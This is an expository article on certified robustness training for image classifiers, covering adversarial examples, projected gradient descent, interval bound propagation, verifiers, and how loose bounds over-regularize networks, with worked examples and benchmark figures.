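# Over-regularization by sound bound-based losses, and the case for unsound training objectives

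## Training against a bound and certifying with one

Certified training trains neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that a program can afterwards prove that small changes to an input will not change the network's answer. Interest in such proofs comes from safety-critical uses, where it is not enough that nobody has yet found an input on which the network fails. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) gives the example of systems that advise unmanned aircraft on manoeuvres. The early methods minimise an upper bound on the loss under the worst allowed change. The resulting networks are comparatively easy to certify but make many more mistakes on unaltered inputs than conventionally trained ones. The usual explanation is over-regularization, meaning that the training loss constrains the weights more than robustness, or the proof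 of it, requires.

### Adversarial perturbations and the min-max problem

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes a score for each class, called a logit. Its prediction is the class with the highest logit. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) found that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to a test image could change the prediction arbitrarily. A good classifier should tolerate such changes, since they do not alter what the picture shows. The altered inputs are called adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) stressed that networks often give these wrong answers with high confidence. The standard illustration, still used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), pairs a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly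 with one that looks identical to the human eye but receives another label.

Proving that a network is robust to small input changes requires defining "small". Work on certified training nearly always allows each input coordinate to change independently by at most ε, the perturbation radius. The allowed inputs form a box B<sub>ε</sub>(x) centred at x, with one dimension per pixel value. A network is robust at x if it predicts the correct class t everywhere in that box.

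Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this requirement into a training problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)\sim D}\left[\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), t)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights of the network f, D for the distribution of examples, and L for the loss, in practice the cross-entropy

$$L = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq t} e^{z_i - z_t}\Big)$$

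where z<sub>i</sub> is the logit of class i. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, the highest loss that any allowed perturbation of this example can cause. The outer minimum looks for weights that keep it low on average. Part of the appeal of the formula is that a small enough value is already a guarantee. If the worst-case loss at an example is below ln 2, about 0.69, then the sum in the logarithm is below 1 at every point of the box, so every logit difference z<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>t</sub> is negative and no allowed perturbation can change the answer.

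Nobody can compute the inner maximum at a useful scale. The loss is not concave in the input, the box has thousands of dimensions even for small images, and the exact problem is NP-hard, as Kaulen and colleagues note. Training would also have to solve it again for every example at every step, because the weights keep changing. All practical methods therefore use an estimate instead.

An attack supplies an estimate from below. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss. It starts at a random point of the box and repeats the step

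$$x_{n+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\big(x_n + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_n} L(f_\theta(x_n), t))\big)$$

which moves each pixel by a fixed amount η in the direction that raises the loss, and then clips the result back into the box (the projection Π). The end point is an actual allowed input, so the loss there cannot exceed the worst-case loss. Adversarial training consists of minimising the loss at such points.

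The gap between the loss an attack finds and the true maximum is harder to determine. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that gradient-based search solves the inner maximization well in practice, but acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of this failure, using a handwritten eight and a small convolutional network with ε = 0.1. After 200 PGD steps from each of 10 starting points, the network still classified the worst perturbation found as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same box found a perturbation that the network classified as a two.

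The alternative is an estimate from above: a number that the loss provably cannot exceed anywhere in the box. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, set the worst-case loss between the two estimates:

$$L(f_\theta(x_{\mathrm{adv}}), t) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), t) \;\le\; L_{\mathrm{bound}}(x, t, \epsilon)$$

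A training loss is sound if it is at least as large as the worst-case loss for every network and every example.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to obtain a bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. Gowal and colleagues estimate that it takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes, which makes it practical to run at every training step.

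Describe the box that enters a layer by its centre x̄ and its radius δ, a vector with one half-width per coordinate. At the input, the centre is the image itself and every half-width is ε. A linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b turns this into a box with

$$\text{centre } W\bar{x} + b, \qquad \text{radius } |W|\,\delta$$

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values appear because the largest value of an output neuron occurs where each input coordinate sits at whichever end of its interval pushes that neuron up: the upper end for a positive weight, the lower end for a negative one. For a single neuron this is exact. A ReLU unit, which computes max(0, x), never decreases as its input grows, so IBP simply applies it to both limits. An interval from l to u becomes one from max(0, l) to max(0, u). If both limits are negative the unit outputs zero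 throughout; if both are positive it changes nothing; if they straddle zero the unit is unstable, and the lower limit moves up to zero.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives a toy network, y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. IBP bounds the sum within [−2, 2], the ReLU output within [0, 2], and y within [0, 2], which proves that y is never negative. The bound on y is exact here because y takes every value from 0 to 2.

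IBP does lose precision when two neurons depend on the same inputs. Suppose a network contains two copies of that ReLU unit and outputs their difference, which is zero for every input. IBP bounds each copy separately by [0, 2] and subtracts the intervals to get [−2, 2], because it doesn't account for the fact that the two copies are always equal.

This loss of information can prevent a robust network from being certified. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the training method SABR, gives an example of a small network with two inputs in [−1, 1], a linear layer, a ReLU layer and a second linear layer that outputs two logits. The network predicts class 1 on the whole input box if the logit difference y₂ − y₁ stays below zero there. The true maximum of this difference is −0.3, so the network is robust. IBP gives an upper bound of 0.6, which does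 not rule out that some input flips the prediction.

The error begins after the ReLU layer, where the set of values that occur is not a box. Even the smallest box around that set contains combinations of values that no input produces, and the bounds on the second linear layer's outputs then cover those combinations too. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) use the same network in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* and point out that the smallest box around the final outputs would have sufficed for the proof. The error therefore comes from drawing a new box after every layer, not from describing the network's outputs with a box.

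Some of the slack is easy to remove. If one bounds the two logits separately and then subtracts, the final subtraction adds an error of its own. Gowal and colleagues avoid it by merging the subtraction into the last linear layer, so that they bound each difference z<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>t</sub> directly from the last hidden box. Write u<sub>i</sub> for the upper bound on that difference. The IBP loss is the ordinary cross-entropy with these bounds in place of the actual differences:

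$$L_{\mathrm{IBP}}(x, t, \epsilon) = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq t} e^{u_i}\Big)$$

Cross-entropy grows with every logit difference, so this value cannot be lower than the worst-case loss. For the small network above, the worst-case loss is ln(1 + e<sup>−0.3</sup>), about 0.55, which is below ln 2, while the IBP loss is ln(1 + e<sup>0.6</sup>), about 1.04, which is above it.

With more than two classes, a further gap remains even if every u<sub>i</sub> is exact. The perturbation that most favours class 2 need not be the one that most favours class 3, yet the formula combines both extremes as though a single input produced them. Treating the classes separately can still be useful. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which the network correctly classifies the input with the highest cross-entropy but misclassifies two other inputs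 in the same region. Maximising each logit difference separately exposes those errors, which the worst-case cross-entropy misses.

In practice, Gowal and colleagues minimised a mixture of κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times the IBP loss. They started with κ = 1 and lowered it during training, typically to 1/2, while slowly raising ε from zero to its target. Training did not work well without the gradual increase in ε. Only the IBP term is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, since the ordinary loss can pull the total below the worst-case loss. The literature still counts the method among the sound ones, and the distinction matters little here.

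### Verifiers, and what the accuracy figures mean

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, an example and a radius, and tries to prove that the network is robust within that radius of the example. It is sound if it never reports that a network is robust when it isn't. Incomplete verifiers are sound and fast but may fail to prove a property that holds. IBP is one of them, as the small network shows, so a failed IBP proof does not mean that an adversarial example exists.

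Complete verifiers decide every case, given enough time. Most current ones use branch and bound. They begin with an incomplete method, usually one more precise than IBP. If its bound is too loose, they pick an unstable ReLU and split the problem into two subcases, one where the unit's input is negative and one where it is positive. Within each subcase that unit is linear, so the bound tightens. The splitting continues until the verifier has proved every subcase or found a counterexample. The number of subcases can grow exponentially, so a time limit is unavoidable. Kaulen and colleagues allow the verifier αβ-CROWN 1,000 seconds per image. Gowal and colleagues gave a mixed-integer programming solver ten minutes, then tried a linear relaxation, and counted the image as attackable if neither method could decide whether it was robust.

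Papers report two main figures. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the network classifies every allowed perturbation correctly. Because verifiers run out of time, certified accuracy is a lower limit on the share of inputs at which the network is robust. Many papers also report adversarial accuracy, the share on which the network withstands a particular attack, which is an upper limit on the same share.

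The gap between the two limits depends heavily on how the network was trained. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and a radius of 2/255, *CTBENCH* (Mao et al.) reports a PGD-trained network with a standard accuracy of 88.67%, an adversarial accuracy of 72.41% and a certified accuracy of about zero. The certified figure is a rough estimate, based on the verifier failing to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The true share of robust inputs could lie almost anywhere up to 72%, so the low certified accuracy does not show that the network is fragile. The IBP-trained network has an adversarial accuracy of 56.10% and a certified accuracy of 55.99%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within about 0.1 percentage points. However, its standard accuracy is 67.49%, about 21 points lower than the PGD-trained network's.

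### The usual test bed

Most comparisons in the field use three image datasets and a few radii. Most also use CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network that Kaulen and colleagues call the de facto standard architecture. The accuracies in the table come from *CTBENCH* and are for a CNN7 trained without any attempt at robustness.

| Dataset | Content | Perturbation radius ε | Standard accuracy, ordinary training |
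|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 0.1 and 0.3 | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs, 10 classes | 2/255 and 8/255 | 91.27% |
| TinyImageNet | Small colour photographs, 200 classes | 1/255 | 47.96% |

The radii refer to pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so 2/255 means two of the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary digital image. None of these changes would trouble a human viewer much, though 0.3 on MNIST is nearly a third of the range. The last column helps when comparing certified accuracies across datasets. A certified accuracy of 25% would be poor on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but on TinyImageNet it is more than half of what the same architecture achieves with no robustness requirement.

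### Two uses of one bound

This procedure uses bounds at two points. During training, the gradient of the bound helps determine the weights. After training, a verifier uses a bound to prove a property of the resulting network. Only this proof gives a guarantee, and it does not depend on how the weights were found. Melis and colleagues likewise observe that verification certifies robustness only after training.

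Soundness is indispensable in certification but optional in training, where several recent methods do without it. If a programming error made the IBP loss too low throughout training, the network might be worse, or conceivably better, but any proof that a correct verifier then produced would still be valid. If the verifier had the same kind of error, the published certified accuracy could include images on which the network is not robust.

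Because IBP is sound, the network is provably robust at a training image whenever the bounds u<sub>i</sub> for that image are all negative. But the next gradient step changes the weights, and certified accuracy is measured on test images, which need their own proofs. Those proofs don't have to use the training bound. Gowal and colleagues trained with IBP and certified with an exact solver, partly because earlier work had found that training against one verification procedure tends to produce networks that only that procedure can verify.

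One reason to want soundness in training is that a loss that never understates the worst case does not reward robustness the bound cannot establish, so it should favour networks that are easy to certify later. But the IBP loss also penalises the small network with its −0.3 and 0.6, which is already robust. It is as much an empirical question as a theoretical one whether, given a sound verifier at the end, a training loss that always stays above the worst-case loss selects better weights than one that sometimes falls below it.

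## How a loose bound penalises accuracy

To trace what the excess in a loose bound does to the weights, Müller and colleagues split the bound in two. IBP encloses each logit difference z<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>t</sub> in an interval, and the upper end of that interval is its centre c<sub>i</sub> plus its half-width r<sub>i</sub>. The IBP loss is therefore

$$L_{\mathrm{IBP}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq t} e^{c_i + r_i}\Big)$$

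The centre c<sub>i</sub> stays close to the logit difference on the unaltered image as long as few ReLUs are unstable, and lowering it then makes the correct answer more secure. A linear layer maps the centre of the incoming box to the centre of the outgoing one, and so does a ReLU whose input cannot change sign. Only an unstable ReLU shifts the centre, upwards by (δ − |x̄|)/2, where x̄ and δ are the centre and half-width of its input interval.

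The radius r<sub>i</sub> includes both the amount by which an allowed perturbation can actually raise the logit difference and the slack that IBP adds by drawing a new box after every layer. The loss depends only on the sum c<sub>i</sub> + r<sub>i</sub>, so a fragile network and a robust one with a loose bound can have the same loss.

### An example that is already robust

A two-class classifier has a single logit difference m, which is negative when the answer is correct. Suppose m is −2 on the unaltered image and −0.5 under the worst allowed perturbation, while the IBP bound is +1. If the IBP interval is still centred at −2, its radius is 3, of which half is real movement and half is slack. The table gives the loss ln(1 + e<sup>m</sup>) at each of the three values, and its slope e<sup>m</sup>/(1 + e<sup>m</sup>), which measures how strongly the gradient pulls m down.

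| Value of m | Loss | Slope | Loss after halving the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (unaltered image) | 0.127 | 0.12 | 0.313 |
| −0.5 (true worst case) | 0.474 | 0.38 | 0.576 |
| +1 (IBP bound) | 1.313 | 0.73 | 0.974 |

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so even training on the exact worst case would still produce a gradient on this example. Training on the bound produces a gradient about twice as large as that, and six times as large as ordinary training would, although no allowed perturbation changes the model's prediction.

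The last column shows the effect of halving the last layer's weights and bias, which halves all three values of m. The network becomes less confident of a correct answer, so both the ordinary loss and the true worst-case loss go up. But the IBP loss goes down, because the bound was positive and has moved towards zero. Gradient descent on the IBP loss therefore favours a change that makes the network worse on this example by both of the other measures.

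Real training does not have to shrink a whole layer at once, and the formula for the last layer shows where the pressure falls. Let w<sub>k</sub> be the weight from hidden unit k to the logit difference, b the bias, and [l<sub>k</sub>, h<sub>k</sub>] the interval that IBP has computed for that unit's output. Then

$$c + r = b + \sum_{w_k > 0} w_k h_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} w_k l_k$$

A unit with a negative weight is evidence for the correct class, and the bound uses its lowest value. If the unit is unstable, that value is zero, so the unit contributes nothing to the bound, however strongly it responds to the actual image. For evidence for the wrong class, the bound uses the highest value, even if no single input produces both extremes. Making a helpful but unstable unit's weight larger in magnitude would improve classification without changing the bound. To lower the bound, training has to reduce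 the weights that favour the wrong class or narrow the intervals from earlier layers.

A ReLU that is off for the whole box always outputs zero, so its interval is the narrowest possible. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) observed in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* that IBP training pushes units into this state for that reason. A unit that is always off carries no information about the image and passes no gradient back, so the network loses capacity.

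The slack depends on the weights, and training can remove much of it. When Müller and colleagues recomputed the robust loss of an IBP-trained network with DeepPoly, a more precise incomplete verifier, the loss did not improve at all. A small gap between the bound and the true worst-case loss at the end of training does not show that the bound was harmless, because training may have closed the gap by moving the weights to values that reduce accuracy.

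### How boxes grow

The weight of the radius term depends on how fast boxes widen as they pass through the network. Müller and colleagues define a layer's growth rate as its average output radius divided by its input radius. For a linear layer and a box with equal sides, the growth rate at an output neuron is the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights. They give a range of 10 to 100 for most linear and convolutional layers. In their measurements on the CNN7 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, only the PGD-trained network fits that range well. The table lists the mean growth rate of each layer under PGD, IBP and their own method SABR, which propagates a smaller box inside the allowed one.

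| Layer | PGD | SABR | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 4.56 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Convolution 2 | 11.88 | 3.21 | 2.54 |
| Convolution 3 | 11.29 | 4.19 | 17.81 |
| Convolution 4 | 20.86 | 4.48 | 6.60 |
| Convolution 5 | 22.47 | 5.62 | 31.77 |
| Fully connected 1 | 30.60 | 19.52 | 32.25 |
| Fully connected 2 | 40.07 | 34.32 | 97.20 |

The growth factors of successive layers multiply. If seven linear layers each widen the box tenfold, and the six ReLU layers between them each halve it, the box becomes about 156,000 times wider.

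The problem is present before training starts. Shi and colleagues calculated that in an untrained network, a linear layer and its ReLU together multiply the expected width of the bounds by (n/2)·E|W|, where n is the number of inputs per neuron and E|W| is the mean absolute weight. With Xavier initialization, a common default for ordinary training, this factor is √n/4, or 45.25 for a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs. This growth is part of the reason earlier IBP training needed such a long, gradual increase of ε. Shi and colleagues instead drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

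The ½ in their formula comes from the ReLU and depends on the centres of the incoming intervals being distributed symmetrically around zero. Each interval centred at x̄ is then matched by its mirror image at −x̄, and the ReLU halves their combined width. The symmetry holds at initialization, but in trained networks more units are off than on, so the centres tend to be negative and the growth rate comes to depend on the size of the box.

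For a very narrow box, a unit that is on passes its interval unchanged and a unit that is off outputs zero, so the growth rate equals the share of active units. For a very wide box nearly every interval straddles zero and the rate approaches one half. The transition between the two follows from the derivative of the mean output radius with respect to the input radius δ:

$$\frac{d}{d\delta}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_{\mathrm{out}}] = \tfrac{1}{2}P(-\delta < \bar{x} < \delta) + P(\bar{x} > \delta)$$

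Each unstable unit adds half as much to the derivative as each active one, and inactive units add nothing. Widening the box makes some inactive units unstable, which raises the derivative, and some active units unstable, which lowers it. Müller and colleagues assume that centres are more frequent at −z than at z for every positive z. The increase then always outweighs the decrease, which gives their theorem that the mean output radius grows faster than linearly with the input radius.

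The paper's example, a piecewise uniform distribution, illustrates the size of the effect. If three quarters of the centres lie evenly between −1 and 0 and the rest evenly between 0 and 1, the mean output radius is δ/4 + δ²/8. Increasing δ tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, makes the output about fourteen times as wide. The extra growth is modest for one layer, but it compounds because the next layer receives the wider box.

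The assumption is stronger than it may look, since a majority of inactive units does not guarantee that negative centres are more frequent at every distance from zero. The measured losses are at least consistent with the argument. In the networks trained with IBP and SABR, the robust loss rose roughly exponentially with the size of the propagated box. In a PGD-trained network, the error grew only slightly faster than linearly. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the network's large share of unstable units, especially in the later layers, where each ReLU layer simply halves the width. So for networks already trained with interval bounds, shrinking the box in the loss reduces the radius term more than proportionally.

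The growth rates in the table also show that over-regularization by IBP does not simply make all weights small. In the last five layers, the IBP-trained network has larger mean growth rates than the SABR-trained one, and its highest rate in the fifth convolution is 272.52, compared with 61.31 for the PGD-trained network. These rates include every incoming weight, even those from units that are off throughout the box and pass on no width, so a network can have large weights but narrow boxes if most of its units are off.

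### Gradients and inactive units after training

Müller and colleagues checked for both effects on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. In one experiment, they compared the gradient of the robust loss used to train a network with the gradient of the standard cross-entropy loss, for one IBP-trained and one SABR-trained network. The cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular, averaged 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR over the test set. A small step following the IBP gradient therefore reduces the standard loss 56% as much as an equally long step following the standard loss's own gradient.

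When Müller and colleagues replaced the ordinary cross-entropy with the cross-entropy on adversarial examples, the similarities were 0.80 for IBP and 0.91 for SABR. The IBP gradient is therefore much closer to the gradient of adversarial training than to that of ordinary training, and some of its deviation from the ordinary gradient may simply be necessary for robustness. They also evaluated each loss on the network trained with it, so the comparison between IBP and SABR involves different weights as well as different losses.

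The activation counts come from the same setting. The first column of numbers is for the unaltered images, and the other three are for the whole box. Interval bounds are used to determine which units count as unstable.

| Training | Active on the image | Active on the whole box | Inactive on the whole box | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2% | 25.6% | 73.2% | 1.18% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 34.3% | 62.0% | 3.67% |
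| PGD | 36.5% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 65.5% |

On actual images, the SABR-trained network uses nearly as many units as the PGD-trained one and about 37% more than the IBP-trained one. It has three times as many unstable units as the IBP-trained network, but far fewer than the PGD-trained one. The figure of 65.5% unstable units for the PGD-trained network is probably too high, because loose interval bounds also count units that no allowed input can switch. Even so, the figures show that c<sub>i</sub> can safely be read as the clean logit difference for the SABR- and IBP-trained networks, but not for the PGD-trained one.

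A low share of active units does not by itself prove over-regularization. For MNIST at a radius of 0.1, Mao and colleagues report in *CTBENCH* that two later methods with unsound losses, TAPS and MTL-IBP, switch off more units than IBP yet reach higher standard and certified accuracy. At 0.3, the same two methods keep more units active than IBP. Keeping the units the network needs seems to be what matters, and the share alone cannot measure that.

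### Over-regularization or the cost of robustness?

Robustness itself may reduce accuracy, in which case the IBP-trained network loses only the accuracy that any robust network must lose. This is plausible because, as Müller and colleagues note, a locally robust network has to disregard high-frequency features of the image, some of which help to classify it. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is well known from adversarial training but remains mostly unexplored for certified training of this kind.

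Comparing IBP with adversarial training does not show whether the loose bound reduces accuracy. IBP's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is 21 points lower, but that loss might be necessary to obtain a proof of robustness, which would be a legitimate trade-off.

A better test is to weaken the penalty and watch certified accuracy. If the constraint was necessary, either for robustness or for proving it, relaxing it should raise standard accuracy and lower certified accuracy. If both rise, the part of the constraint that was removed had lowered standard accuracy without helping to make the network robust or to prove that it was. Certified accuracy can rise with standard accuracy because it counts only images that the network classifies correctly.

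In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues used the same architecture and verifier for all methods. At 2/255, they measured 77.86% standard and 63.61% certified accuracy for SABR, against 67.49% and 55.99% for IBP. The two networks are provably robust on nearly the same share of the images they classify correctly, 82% for SABR and 83% for IBP, so SABR's higher certified accuracy comes from classifying more images correctly. A weak verifier cannot explain the gap, because the IBP-trained network's certified accuracy is already within about 0.1 points of its adversarial accuracy.

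SABR is convenient for this test because one setting, the subselection ratio λ, controls the strength of the penalty. λ is the radius of the propagated box divided by ε, and at λ = 1 the method is interval bound propagation (IBP). Müller and colleagues trained networks with λ between 0.0125 and 1 and evaluated them on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. As λ fell, standard and adversarial accuracy rose. Certified accuracy, measured with their most precise verifier, also rose at first, then declined once the penalty became too weak for certification. By the test above, the initial rise in certified accuracy indicates over-regularization, and the later decline is the trade-off that the objection describes. Mao and colleagues found the same pattern in their study of IBP.

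The IBP baseline was badly tuned to some extent, but SABR remains more accurate when both methods are tuned better. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically over the training settings of each method and found that IBP does better with more weight on the ordinary loss than had been usual. Their best configurations at 2/255 include an IBP-trained network with 71.40% standard and 55.54% certified accuracy, and a SABR-trained network with 81.96% and 64.11%. They tuned both methods on the test set, which inflates the results, but this alone seems unlikely to explain a difference of more than eight points in certified accuracy.

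The verdict does not carry over to larger radii. With a small three-layer network on CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues found that the regularization from IBP lowered certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005, a little over 1/255, but raised it at radii of 0.01 and above. In line with this, Müller and colleagues set λ for the CNN7 to 0.1 at 2/255 and to 0.7 at 8/255, where most of the box has to stay in the loss. At 8/255, *CTBENCH* reports that SABR is 4.2 points ahead of IBP in standard accuracy but only 0.06 points ahead in certified accuracy. After tuning by Kaulen and colleagues, SABR reaches 54.93% standard and 34.96% certified accuracy, against 52.59% and 35.09% for IBP. SABR's gain of about two points in standard accuracy for a loss of about a tenth of a point in certified accuracy is consistent with an ordinary trade-off, so the test gives little reason to call the IBP penalty excessive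 at this radius.

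## When interval bounds are exact, and what that demands of the weights

Deep linear networks apply several weight matrices in succession with no ReLUs in between. They are the easiest networks for working out how much IBP training must restrict the weights to make its bounds exact. A single matrix could compute the same function, so they have little use as classifiers. But IBP still bounds them one layer at a time, and loses precision for a reason that also applies to ReLU networks. Mao and colleagues built most of their theory of IBP on this case.

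### Paths that cancel

The layer-wise box is the box that IBP computes around the network's outputs. The optimal box is the smallest box that contains every true output. If the outputs are the logit differences z<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>t</sub> of a continuous classifier, each upper limit of the optimal box is a value that some allowed input produces. The classifier is therefore robust exactly when all those limits are negative.

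For two layers with weight matrices W<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub>, both boxes have the same centre, the network's output on the unaltered input. Their radii are

$$r_{\mathrm{opt}} = |W_2 W_1|\,\epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\mathrm{IBP}} = |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\epsilon$$

where ε stands for the vector of input half-widths. The only difference is whether one takes absolute values after multiplying the matrices or before. For input j and output i, the entries of the two matrices are

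$$\Big|\sum_k (W_2)_{ik}(W_1)_{kj}\Big| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_k \big|(W_2)_{ik}(W_1)_{kj}\big|$$

Each product belongs to one path, from input j through hidden unit k to output i. Suppose raising an input by one unit raises the output by 3 along one path and lowers it by 2 along another. The true effect is 1, but IBP gives 5 because it bounds the hidden units separately and so misses every cancellation between paths. With more layers, the exact radius becomes |W<sub>L</sub>⋯W<sub>1</sub>|ε and the IBP radius becomes |W<sub>L</sub>|⋯|W<sub>1</sub>|ε, and IBP misses cancellations at every hidden layer.

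Mao and colleagues define the propagation tightness τ of an output as the width of the optimal box divided by the width of the layer-wise (IBP) box. At τ = 1 the IBP bound is exact, and at τ = 0.1 nine tenths of its width is slack. Multiplying all weights by a constant changes both widths by the same factor, so τ stays the same. Shi and colleagues had used "tightness" to mean the width of the IBP box itself, which does change with the scale of the weights.

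### A network with four paths per output

Take two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and let both layers use the same matrix:

$$W_1 = W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad |W_2||W_1| = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The hidden units compute the sum and difference of the inputs, and the outputs are the sum and difference of the hidden units, 2x₁ and 2x₂. The two paths from x₂ to the first output have weight products +1 and −1, which cancel, so x₂ has no effect on that output. But IBP adds the absolute values of these products, for a total of 2. The true radius of each output is 2ε and the IBP radius is 4ε, so τ is 0.5.

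This is enough to stop IBP from verifying a robust network. Suppose the outputs are logit differences, the input is (−0.15, −0.15) and ε is 0.1. Both outputs are −0.3 and can rise to at most −0.1, so the network is robust. IBP can't prove this because its upper bound is +0.1.

Replacing each −1 with +1 makes every path product positive and τ equal to 1. Both outputs at the same input are now −0.6 with a radius of 0.4, and IBP proves robustness. But both outputs are now 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the network gives the same outputs for (−0.15, −0.15) and (−0.45, 0.15). The original network gave −0.9 and +0.3 for the second input, which is a different prediction.

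Exactness does not always require going that far. The table shows the effect of replacing the −1 in both matrices with a number t. It gives the radii of the first and second outputs as multiples of ε.

| t | Outputs | True radii | IBP radii | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2x₁ and 2x₂ | 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 0.5x₁ + 1.25x₂ | 2.5 and 1.75 | 3.5 and 2.75 | 0.71 and 0.64 |
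| 0 | 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ (both) | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 1 and 1 |

At t = 0 the bounds are exact, the outputs are still distinct, and both IBP radii are at their minimum. But the first output is more sensitive than at t = −1, because its true radius has grown from 2ε to 3ε. A loss that depends on the IBP radius rewards this change. Setting a weight to zero also removes paths, and so does IBP training when it switches units off.

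### Most of the signs are not free

Mao and colleagues call a network propagation invariant if its optimal and layer-wise boxes coincide for every input box. A two-layer linear network has this property if and only if, for each input and each output, no two paths between them have weight products of opposite sign. This follows from the triangle inequality, because the absolute value of a sum equals the sum of the absolute values only when no two terms have opposite signs.

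The condition applies to each input-output pair separately, but when no weight is zero, it also constrains the signs across pairs. For any hidden unit k, all paths from input j to output i must have the same sign as the path through k, so the sign of the end-to-end entry (W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>)<sub>ij</sub> is the sign of (W<sub>2</sub>)<sub>ik</sub> times the sign of (W<sub>1</sub>)<sub>kj</sub>. For any two inputs and two outputs, the product of the four end-to-end signs is positive, because the sign of each of the four weights connecting them to k occurs twice in it. Any three of the end-to-end signs therefore determine the fourth.

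In a square end-to-end matrix with d rows, the signs in one row and one column therefore determine all the others, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 out of 100. No two-layer network with non-zero weights can compute even the sum and difference of two inputs with exact interval bounds, because the matrix for this has three positive entries and one negative one.

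Any two rows of such a matrix have either the same signs throughout or opposite signs throughout. If the outputs are logits, one pixel cannot count in favour of both "cat" and "dog" while another counts in favour of "cat" and against "dog". Among ten logits, at least five must move in the same direction as one another in response to any given pixel, and these are the same five for every pixel. A classifier could still distinguish these classes by the size of the response, but it has much less flexibility in how it combines evidence from different pixels.

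Zero weights loosen the constraint because they leave fewer paths whose signs must agree. A network can compute 2x₁ and 2x₂ exactly if its first matrix is the identity and its second is twice the identity, which gives each output a single path. Any linear map has exact IBP bounds if the first layer copies the inputs and the second applies the map, though copying the inputs requires a hidden layer at least as wide as the input. Whether the bounds are exact therefore depends on both the function and how the network divides it between its layers.

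### Tightness in ReLU networks

A ReLU network behaves like a linear one wherever the set of active units stays the same. Mao and colleagues use this to define a local tightness at a given input. For each layer, let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. The local tightness of each output is then the ratio of the corresponding entries of

$$|W_L D_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_1|\,\mathbf{1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad |W_L|\, D_{L-1} \cdots D_1\, |W_1|\,\mathbf{1}$$

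where **1** is a vector of ones. This is the value that τ approaches as the input box shrinks to a point. It takes only matrix products to compute, whereas the exact τ for a box of finite size requires the true output limits.

To measure the approximation's error, Mao and colleagues computed those limits exactly with mixed-integer programming for a three-layer convolutional network. On MNIST, for networks trained with PGD or IBP at a radius of 0.05, the average relative error stayed below 0.5% up to the training radius and reached 2.2% at twice that radius. On CIFAR-10, with a training radius of 0.005, the error was under 0.3% for the PGD-trained network, while local tightness overestimated the true value by about 1.2% for the IBP-trained one. These errors are small compared with the differences in τ between training methods. But exact computation was feasible only for a small network, and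 local tightness leaves out unstable units, which may be numerous in a large PGD-trained network.

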